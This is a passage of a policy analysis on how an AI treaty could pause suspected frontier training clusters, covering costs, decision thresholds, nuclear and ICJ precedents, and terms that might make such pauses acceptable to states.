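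The August document also describes how to lift a pause in stages. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted research jobs that could run code or use tools with possible access to the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume. It moved safety work to the more secure systems first. Inspectors could do the same with a flagged cluster, releasing the services they had verified and keeping the unexplained jobs stopped.

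On September 28, during the later pause, OpenAI went further and argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would put the burden on the developer even when there had been no alarm.

#### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and also halts it if the system itself goes down. The delay occurs because the computers running the models store their permission to continue for a short time before checking it again, according to 日本時事新聞. This is close to a lapsing license with a very short term, although it runs on software that the company controls and could change.

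The system might not stop every kind of training. It connects to jobs in which a model produces output, including the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Pretraining involves no such attempts, so a treaty would probably need a separate switch to pause it.

The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes someone to decide to stop the job. In September the alert and the human review took 18 minutes, and most of the delay came afterward. Under a treaty with equally fast switches, governments could still spend days arguing over whether to use them.

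#### Why the case says little about states

OpenAI's experience is good evidence that a developer can halt frontier training for 11 days, keep its public services running and then resume, but it is much weaker evidence that a government would agree to do so. OpenAI accepted that the incident had happened and wanted to find the cause. It also set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them. An accused state would deny the violation and would have to let others judge whether it had met the conditions, including a rival that might gain from a long delay.

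No foreign inspectors had to confirm that OpenAI's chips had stopped, either. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems on October 22, three weeks after training had resumed. In a treaty case, other states would want to know about such problems before the chips were turned back on. The 11-day pause was also shorter than even the 14-day fast path for an inquiry, so the case doesn't show whether anyone would tolerate a pause of several months.

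Anthropic's more recent decision to delay training has the same limitation, because the company chose the delay and can also end it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has delayed the first stage of training for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns.

### What a pause leaves running

A pause applies only to the specified hardware, so if the accused state has copied a recent checkpoint, it can continue the run on other machines. The 88 days of training left in the example would still take 88 days on an undeclared cluster of the same size, but about six days on one as powerful as Colossus 2. If the run continued on a declared cluster, monitors there should raise a second alarm, which gives a violator more reason to use hidden chips.

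Those chips need not be in one place. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and 20 such sites would match the flagged cluster. They therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for secret data centers. A pause order could also require the state to account for all its other chips, but this would make the inquiry much larger.

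Stopping the run doesn't remove what it has already produced. By day 12 the cluster has performed about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI estimates for Llama 3.1-405B. If the developer has saved a usable checkpoint, the accused state can run that model on far fewer chips than training required. It can also use the model to generate training data for another model.

Researchers can keep working on other machines during a pause. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, a training run that would take 100 days at the start of a 149-day pause would take about 64 days by the end. The original run might not benefit, but the accused state could abandon it and start a more efficient one elsewhere. The MIRI draft's limits on research are meant to prevent this, but inspectors would find it much harder to check that researchers had stopped work than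 that a data center was switched off.

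## Whether the accused state would accept a pause

A government that was breaking the treaty would object to a pause because the pause would stop the run. An innocent government might object just as strongly, because it would lose the use of its chips through someone else's mistake. Its loss would depend mainly on how long the chips were idle and what they had been used for.

### What idle chips cost

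Rental prices give a rough value for the computing that a pause wastes. In late November 2026 an H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). For the cluster in the running example, that comes to

100,000 chips × $2.95 × 24 hours ≈ $7.1 million a day

or $212 million for 30 days. Other measures of the price give similar results. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October. With these two prices, the daily cost would be $6.6 million or $8.5 million.

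| Length of the pause | 100,000 H100s | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (fast path) | $99 million | $1.5 billion |
| 30 days | $212 million | $3.1 billion |
| 60 days (running example) | $425 million | $6.3 billion |
| 134 days (slow path) | $949 million | $14 billion |

At the MIRI draft's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 100,000 chips cost about $3.1 billion. A 30-day pause would lose the owner rental value equal to about 7 percent of that. Switching the chips off would save about $290,000 a day in electricity, or 4 percent of the rental value, assuming the cluster draws 150 megawatts and power costs $80 a megawatt-hour.

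The rental price understates the loss if the owner cannot find other chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of AI chip in early 2026, and that customers who had capacity would not give it up despite higher prices. In such a market, an accused state would be very unlikely to find 100,000 replacements to rent at short notice.

Pausing only the suspected job would cost much less. If that job uses a fifth of the chips and the rest keep working, a 30-day pause would cost about $42 million.

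### Costs without a market price

The cluster's customers might include hospitals, banks and government offices. During a pause, some would lose a service they rely on, and others would switch permanently to a competitor. If the armed forces also used the cluster, their government could see a pause during a crisis as a threat to the country's defense.

The accused state might also fall behind its rivals, although this depends on the treaty. The MIRI draft prohibits frontier training for everyone, so pausing a cluster that was following the rules would mostly interrupt inference and small approved runs. The state could lose more under a treaty that allowed frontier training. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and a 60-day delay would use up more than a quarter of it.

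Inspectors who check the cluster may learn things their governments can use later. Daley describes this as a basic problem of arms control, because access that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses for it to exploit in a crisis or war. Even without inspectors, the rival learns what the cluster was for if an intelligence agency's work slows down on the day the chips stop.

Finally, a government that stops its chips after one accusation may expect more accusations. In the earlier illustration, a country with 200 monitored clusters had 40 false alarms a year. If every false alarm idled 100,000 H100s for 60 days, the country would lose $17 billion of computing a year. That would be only 3.3 percent of its total computing if all its clusters were that size, but few governments would volunteer to accept this loss.

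### When a pause is worth ordering

Whoever decides on a pause may stop an innocent cluster or let a violator finish. A simple rule compares the expected cost of these two mistakes. The pause is worth ordering if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *p* is the probability of a violation, *H* is the harm that the pause would prevent if there is one, and *C* is the cost of pausing an innocent cluster. Rearranged, the rule is to pause when *p* is greater than *C*/(*H* + *C*).

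*H* is usually less than all the harm a prohibited model could do, because a pause helps only if the run would otherwise finish before anyone stopped it. Suppose, for illustration, that the finished model would do $100 billion of harm. In the running example, the chips would stop 15 days before the end of the run even without a pause. The run could still finish first if it is shorter than inspectors think or the inquiry takes longer than they expect. If there is a 10 percent chance of the run finishing first, *H* is $10 billion.

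The next table applies the rule to three inquiries when the run has 90 days left. The chances in the third column are also invented, and *C* includes only the idle chips.

| Length of the inquiry | Cost of idle chips | Chance that the run would finish first | Harm prevented | Pause if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $99 million | 0.1% | $0.1 billion | 50% |
| 60 days | $425 million | 10% | $10 billion | 4% |
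| 134 days | $949 million | 80% | $80 billion | 1.2% |

If an inquiry will be slow, much weaker evidence is enough to justify a pause than if it will be quick, even though the longer pause is more disruptive. When the inquiry takes only two weeks, inspectors can usually let the cluster keep running.

A new alarm might not meet any of these thresholds. With about a hundred false alarms for every true one, as in the earlier illustration, the probability of a violation is only about 1 percent. But if inspectors could dismiss nine in ten false alarms by testing the device and checking the logs, the probability of a violation would be about 9 percent for each remaining alarm, which would justify a pause in both of the longer inquiries. Testing before pausing therefore seems right unless the run has only days left.

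The rule depends heavily on the estimate of harm. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who shared their concern might put the harm at $100 trillion instead of $100 billion. In the running example, that person would order a pause whenever the probability of a violation exceeded 1 in 24,000, which almost any alarm would meet. A government that thought the suspected model no more dangerous than existing ones would almost never order one. Evidence from the cluster cannot settle this disagreement, so states would have to agree on a threshold before the first alarm.

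### Why the two sides disagree about the same evidence

Suppose both governments accept a 9 percent probability of a violation and agree that a 60-day pause would prevent $10 billion of harm. They may still disagree about the pause because their costs differ. In the next table, the accused state's full cost is $2 billion, including interrupted services, exposed secrets and lost time. The accuser gains $500 million from its rival's lost time. Both figures are invented.

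| Who is deciding | Cost of pausing an innocent cluster | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral body that counts only idle chips | $425 million | $0.9 billion | $0.4 billion | Yes |
| A neutral body that counts every cost to the accused | $2 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.8 billion | No |
| The accuser | A gain of $500 million | $0.9 billion | A gain of $0.5 billion | Yes |
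| An accused state that knows it is innocent | $2 billion | None | $2 billion | No |

The accuser would want a pause even if it were certain there was no violation, because it gains from halting a legitimate run. The accused state would refuse even if outsiders thought a violation likely, because it either knows that a pause would prevent nothing or wants to finish a prohibited run. Better monitoring can bring the two governments' estimates of the probability of a violation closer together without changing what either wants.

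States would find it easier to agree to pauses years before any accusation, when each expects to be the accuser in some cases and the accused in others. If each country faced 40 false alarms a year and tests dismissed nine in ten, it would suffer four mistaken pauses a year, which would together cost it $8 billion, counting all losses. If a successful violation by its rival would do it $100 billion of harm, the system is worth that cost if it lowers the yearly chance of such a violation by more than 8 percentage points. If the country lost only the rental value of its idle chips, a reduction of 1.7 points would be enough. A government that expects few violations may therefore still accept pauses, provided they cost an innocent state little.

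### Earlier freezes and suspensions

States have agreed to stop disputed activities before, and courts have ordered them to. The next table includes one case in which a government ordered a company to stop.

| Case | What had to stop | What the accused received | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production | Fuel oil and a promise of two reactors | About 8 years |
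| Iran, 2003 | Uranium enrichment | Negotiations and a delay in its referral to the Security Council | About 2 years |
| Russia, 2022 | The invasion of Ukraine | Nothing | Russia never complied |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Access to two AI models | Nothing | 19 days |

#### The IAEA's clause on urgent action

Paragraph 18 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement deals with a state that uses a legal dispute to gain time. If the agency's board decides that some action is essential and urgent for verifying that no one has diverted nuclear material, it can demand that action immediately, even if a formal dispute is under way. A state can take many other disagreements to arbitration, where the parties have 30 days just to name their arbitrators. Without paragraph 18, a state might argue that inspectors had to wait for the tribunal.

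This is a useful model for the wording of an AI treaty, but it does not authorize a pause. It covers actions that help inspectors, such as opening a building, and does not let the board shut down a reactor on suspicion. States accepted it in advance, as part of a standard agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, so it is poor evidence of what the United States or China would accept. North Korea also refused the board's urgent demand for access in 1993.

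#### North Korea's paid freeze

In October 1994 North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium-producing reactors and related plants under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States promised to arrange 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003. The deal also postponed the dispute over how much plutonium North Korea had already made. North Korea did not have to satisfy inspectors about that until a significant part of the new reactors was complete.

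The freeze held for about eight years, far longer than any inquiry into a training run should take, but it covered only the plutonium program. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterward. In December North Korea broke the seals at its frozen plants and expelled the inspectors. According to UN News' *IAEA board calls for DPR of Korea to comply with safeguards*, the IAEA's board criticized North Korea's interference with the agency's surveillance equipment and wanted the inspectors readmitted. The IAEA (2003) resolution reaffirmed that North Korea's safeguards agreement remained binding. Within days North Korea announced again that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

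When its nuclear freeze collapsed, North Korea still had about 8,000 spent fuel rods that it could process for plutonium. An accused state with a sealed checkpoint would be in a similar position, because it could resume the run as soon as the pause collapsed.

#### Iran's voluntary suspension

On October 21, 2003, after talks with the British, French and German foreign ministers, Iran agreed to suspend all uranium enrichment and reprocessing. According to the Acronym Institute, it also promised to sign the Additional Protocol and resolve its outstanding issues with the IAEA. The two sides soon disagreed about what the suspension covered. Iran at first kept making centrifuge parts, agreed in early 2004 to stop, and resumed that summer. The Paris Agreement of November 2004 extended the suspension to centrifuge production and uranium conversion, the step that turns uranium ore concentrate into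 gas for the centrifuges.

The Europeans accepted in writing that the suspension was voluntary and not a legal obligation. This let Iran stop without conceding wrongdoing, but it also made it easier for Iran to defend resuming. In August 2005, after rejecting a European offer, Iran restarted conversion. In January 2006 it broke the seals at Natanz and resumed enrichment research. The IAEA's board then voted to report Iran to the Security Council.

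Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief negotiator, later said that Iran had installed equipment at its Isfahan conversion plant during the talks. A state with a paused cluster could similarly use the time to improve its algorithms or prepare other chips.

#### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, can order interim measures before it decides a case. It calls them *provisional measures*. Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026), in *The LaGrand effect*, list five conditions that the court normally requires. Each has a plausible counterpart for a flagged cluster:

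| The court's condition | Question after an alarm |
|---|---|
| It appears to have jurisdiction | Does the treaty cover this cluster? |
| The rights claimed are plausible | Does the evidence plausibly point to a violation? |
| The measure is linked to those rights | Would the pause stop the suspected run? |
| There is a risk of irreparable harm | Could a later ruling undo the harm from a finished model? |
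| The matter is urgent | Could the run finish before the ruling? |

The condition about irreparable harm is the best argument for pausing. Other states can't reliably recall a finished model once its owner has copied it, whereas money can make up for most of a cluster's lost time if there was no violation. Money can't make up for exposed secrets, so a pause that needed little inspection would be easier to justify.

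The court can act quickly. In 1999 Germany asked it to halt the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, in Arizona. The court issued an order within about a day, but Arizona executed him on the day of the order. In its 2001 judgment the court declared such orders legally binding.

Governments have since complied in substance about half the time, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026). They have always reported on their compliance when the court ordered them to. Myanmar sent twelve reports totaling almost 1,600 pages, but the post still lists it as an example of noncompliance. An accused state might well send inspectors long reports while its chips kept running. The court published Myanmar's reports in January 2026, and a new rule generally requires it to publish the reports it requests. An AI treaty could similarly require the publication of evidence that does not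 reveal secrets.

Ukraine's case against Russia shows how little a court order can restrain a great power. In March 2022 the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia continued the war. The court also told both countries not to aggravate the dispute. As Gapsa (2022) notes, it did not require Russia to report back, perhaps because it did not expect Russia to comply.

#### The order against Anthropic

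On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1, according to an October article in Lawfare. Anthropic had no veto and no inspectors of its own. The case shows that a capable government can quickly and temporarily restrict an AI company under its own authority. A treaty body could not give such orders to the United States or China, although either government could enforce a pause on its companies if it agreed to one.

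### How a rival could misuse accusations

A government could accuse a rival just before the rival released an important model, or during a military crisis. It could also use repeated accusations to learn what each of the rival's clusters does. Even if inspectors cleared every cluster, the accuser would have gained time or information.

The ICJ's experience suggests that states do use interim procedures for other purposes. According to Saengkrai and Yüksel, only 2 of the court's 40 cases had included a request for provisional measures by 1970. By March 2024, 60 of 164 had. Many requests were surely justified, but the court's president warned in 2025 that states should not use the procedure as a tactic to argue the main case early. Beamguard writes in *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* that some states also use requests to draw attention to a dispute and win international support.

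A hurried decision can also go further than the treaty allows. The ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, then ruled in 2024 that it had no jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's main claims. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* argues that the order had probably lapsed as a result, although Russia still has a duty under general international law not to attack Ukraine. The equivalent in an AI case would be pausing a cluster for months and then finding that the treaty did not cover it.

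Courts have responded by becoming stricter. Since 2001 the ICJ has granted fewer requests in full and more in part. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights limited its interim measures to exceptional cases with an imminent risk of irreparable harm. That court rejected more than half of all requests in 2024, up from about a fifth in 2023, as Beamguard reports. Inspectors could likewise be strict with accusations that rest only on another government's word and more lenient with alarms from tested hardware. But if they demanded too much proof, a short run would finish before anyone ordered a pause.

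### Terms that might make a pause acceptable

#### A short pause that expires by itself

An innocent state needs to know that its chips will not sit idle for years because nobody wants to close the case. Iran's suspension was to last as long as the talks made progress, and Iran ended it when it judged that they had failed. An ICJ order normally lasts until the court decides the main case, which can take years.

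But a fixed end date rewards a violator for stalling. Suppose a pause lasts 30 days and the run has 90 days left. That leaves 120 days for a ruling and a response, which is enough for the 75 days in the running example but not for the 149 days on the slow path. Drafters could solve this by extending the pause by one day for each day the accused state is late with evidence or access. If its own delays accounted for 40 of the 149 days, the pause would last 70 days, and the chips would stop for good 11 days before the run could finish. An innocent state could end its pause by cooperating.

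#### No admission of guilt

The treaty should specify that a pause proves nothing about the accused state. The accuser would lose little from this provision, and Iran's case suggests that it would make a pause easier to accept, since Iran agreed to a suspension it could call voluntary. Unlike Iran's suspension, however, the pause should be a legal duty, because otherwise the accused state could restart its chips at any time without breaking the treaty. States have already accepted, in the IAEA's clause on urgent action, a duty to act before a dispute is over.

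#### A limit to the suspected job

Stopping only the suspected job keeps most services running and reveals less about the rest of the cluster. The ICJ similarly requires that a measure be linked to the disputed right. But a narrow pause can miss other important activity, as North Korea's freeze did when it left out the enrichment program that later led to the deal's collapse. If inspectors had good reason to think the accused state was continuing the run elsewhere, they would need to widen the pause, with a new decision each time so that it did not grow by default.

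#### Compensation from the accuser

A bond could make an accuser weigh the cost of being wrong. It would deposit money when it asked for a pause and forfeit the money to the accused state if the accusation turned out to be false. The right size follows from the decision rule:

bond = cost to the accused state + the accuser's gain from the pause

In the earlier example this is $2.5 billion. After subtracting its gain of $500 million, the accuser would lose $2 billion by stopping an innocent cluster, the same amount the accused state loses. The accuser would then ask for a pause only if the probability of a violation were above 17 percent, the threshold a neutral body would use if it counted every cost.

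Accused states would exaggerate their losses and accusers would deny any gain, so the treaty would need a fixed price per chip per day. A bond based only on the rental value would be $425 million, which is less than the accuser's gain, so it would not deter unjustified accusations. But a large bond would keep poor countries from making justified ones. If a device raised the alarm automatically, there would be no accuser to pay the compensation, so members would need a common fund.

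Full compensation could also tempt a state to cause alarms on purpose, or reward a violator whose guilt inspectors couldn't prove. The treaty should therefore compensate only states that handed over their evidence on time and that the ruling cleared. North Korea's freeze shows that payments can get a state to stop for years. But those payments went to a government that might have been guilty, and the freeze collapsed soon after they ended.

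#### Equal restraint by the accuser

Instead of paying, the accuser could idle as much computing as its rival for the length of the pause. A 60-day pause would then cost the accuser $425 million whether or not the accusation was true, and it would no longer gain time on its rival. If a violation would cause $10 billion of harm, the accuser would ask for a pause only if the probability of a violation were above about 4 percent. This would discourage accusations meant only to slow a rival, and an accused government might find the arrangement easier to defend at home than a payment.

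None of the precedents requires the accuser to match the accused state's pause. The closest is the ICJ's order that both Russia and Ukraine avoid aggravating their dispute. A matching pause could also burden the two sides unequally. The accuser might idle old chips that it hardly used, so inspectors would have to choose which cluster it pauses. A country with few chips could not match a pause of 100,000 chips, so only the largest powers could accuse each other.

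#### A fast, independent review

The accused state should be able to challenge the pause within days, and the people who hear the challenge should gain nothing from the pause. Beamguard cites the European Court of Human Rights, where a rotating panel of judges can decide urgent requests without an oral hearing. A similar panel could apply the five questions in the table above without having to decide whether there was a violation. If inspectors have already tested the device, a decision within three days seems realistic.

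Judges whom both sides would trust are harder to find. In the MIRI draft, the council starts with the United States and China, so the accuser and the accused might be its only members. Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations, reversible concessions and dispute resolution by third parties. A short pause with an outside review would fit that approach and could be tried first on civilian clusters. Both governments might accept three judges from countries without frontier AI companies, but most such countries depend on the United States or China for trade or security.

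A pause with all these features would cost an innocent state far less than an open-ended shutdown. In the running example, pausing a fifth of the chips for 14 days would waste about $20 million of computing, which the accuser could repay in full.

### Why a great power might refuse anyway

Even a pause that caused little disruption would give a foreign body power over a country's data centers, and a great power can refuse with little fear that others will use force. North Korea and Iran agreed to stop under heavy pressure from stronger countries. Russia ignored the International Court of Justice's 2022 order to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and the United States did not stop Walter LaGrand's execution in 1999 after the same court ordered it to try. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted resident inspectors at missile factories under their 1987 treaty, but the inspectors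 could not shut the factories down.

The country with the most advanced AI has the least reason to agree to a pause. Daley argues that if a large lead could bring a lasting advantage, the leader would have no incentive to accept even monitoring, because warning its rival would weaken that advantage. Daley also thinks verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A pause would restrict the leader more than monitoring would, so the same argument applies more strongly to a pause.

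Domestic politics could also make a pause harder to accept. Friedman notes that private companies own America's laboratories and data centers, and that courts rule on property and constitutional claims. A president who idled an American company's chips because of a Chinese accusation could expect a lawsuit and angry hearings in Congress. China's leaders might face fewer legal problems but see outside control of military-linked computing as a threat to the Party. Friedman also reports that Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

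The usual reply is that a refusal is evidence of a violation. If innocent states would normally accept a pause and violators would normally refuse, a refusal should make other governments more suspicious. How much more suspicious they should be depends on the terms of the pause. The next table starts from a 9 percent probability of a violation and uses invented refusal rates.

| Terms of the pause | Innocent states that refuse | Violators that refuse | Probability of a violation after a refusal |
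|---|---|---|---|
| Long, costly and humiliating | 70% | 90% | 11% |
| Short, narrow and compensated | 20% | 80% | 29% |

When the terms of a pause are harsh, most innocent states refuse too, so other governments learn almost nothing from a refusal. Good terms make a refusal harder to explain, which is a reason to offer them even to a government that seems likely to refuse.

But at 29 percent, the accused state is still probably innocent, and that may not justify a drastic response. With the values in Gan's game, a country should end the agreement and restart its own development only if the probability of a violation is above about 79 percent. For a refusal alone to raise the probability from 9 to 79 percent, violators would have to be almost 40 times as likely to refuse as innocent states. No plausible terms would produce that ratio among great powers, since even innocent ones might refuse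 on principle.

Other governments would therefore need milder responses to a refusal, such as sanctions, a halt to chip exports or better defenses against the suspected model. They could also treat the refusal itself as a violation, as the IAEA's board did with North Korea, but they would still have to decide what to do about a run that might be weeks from finishing.
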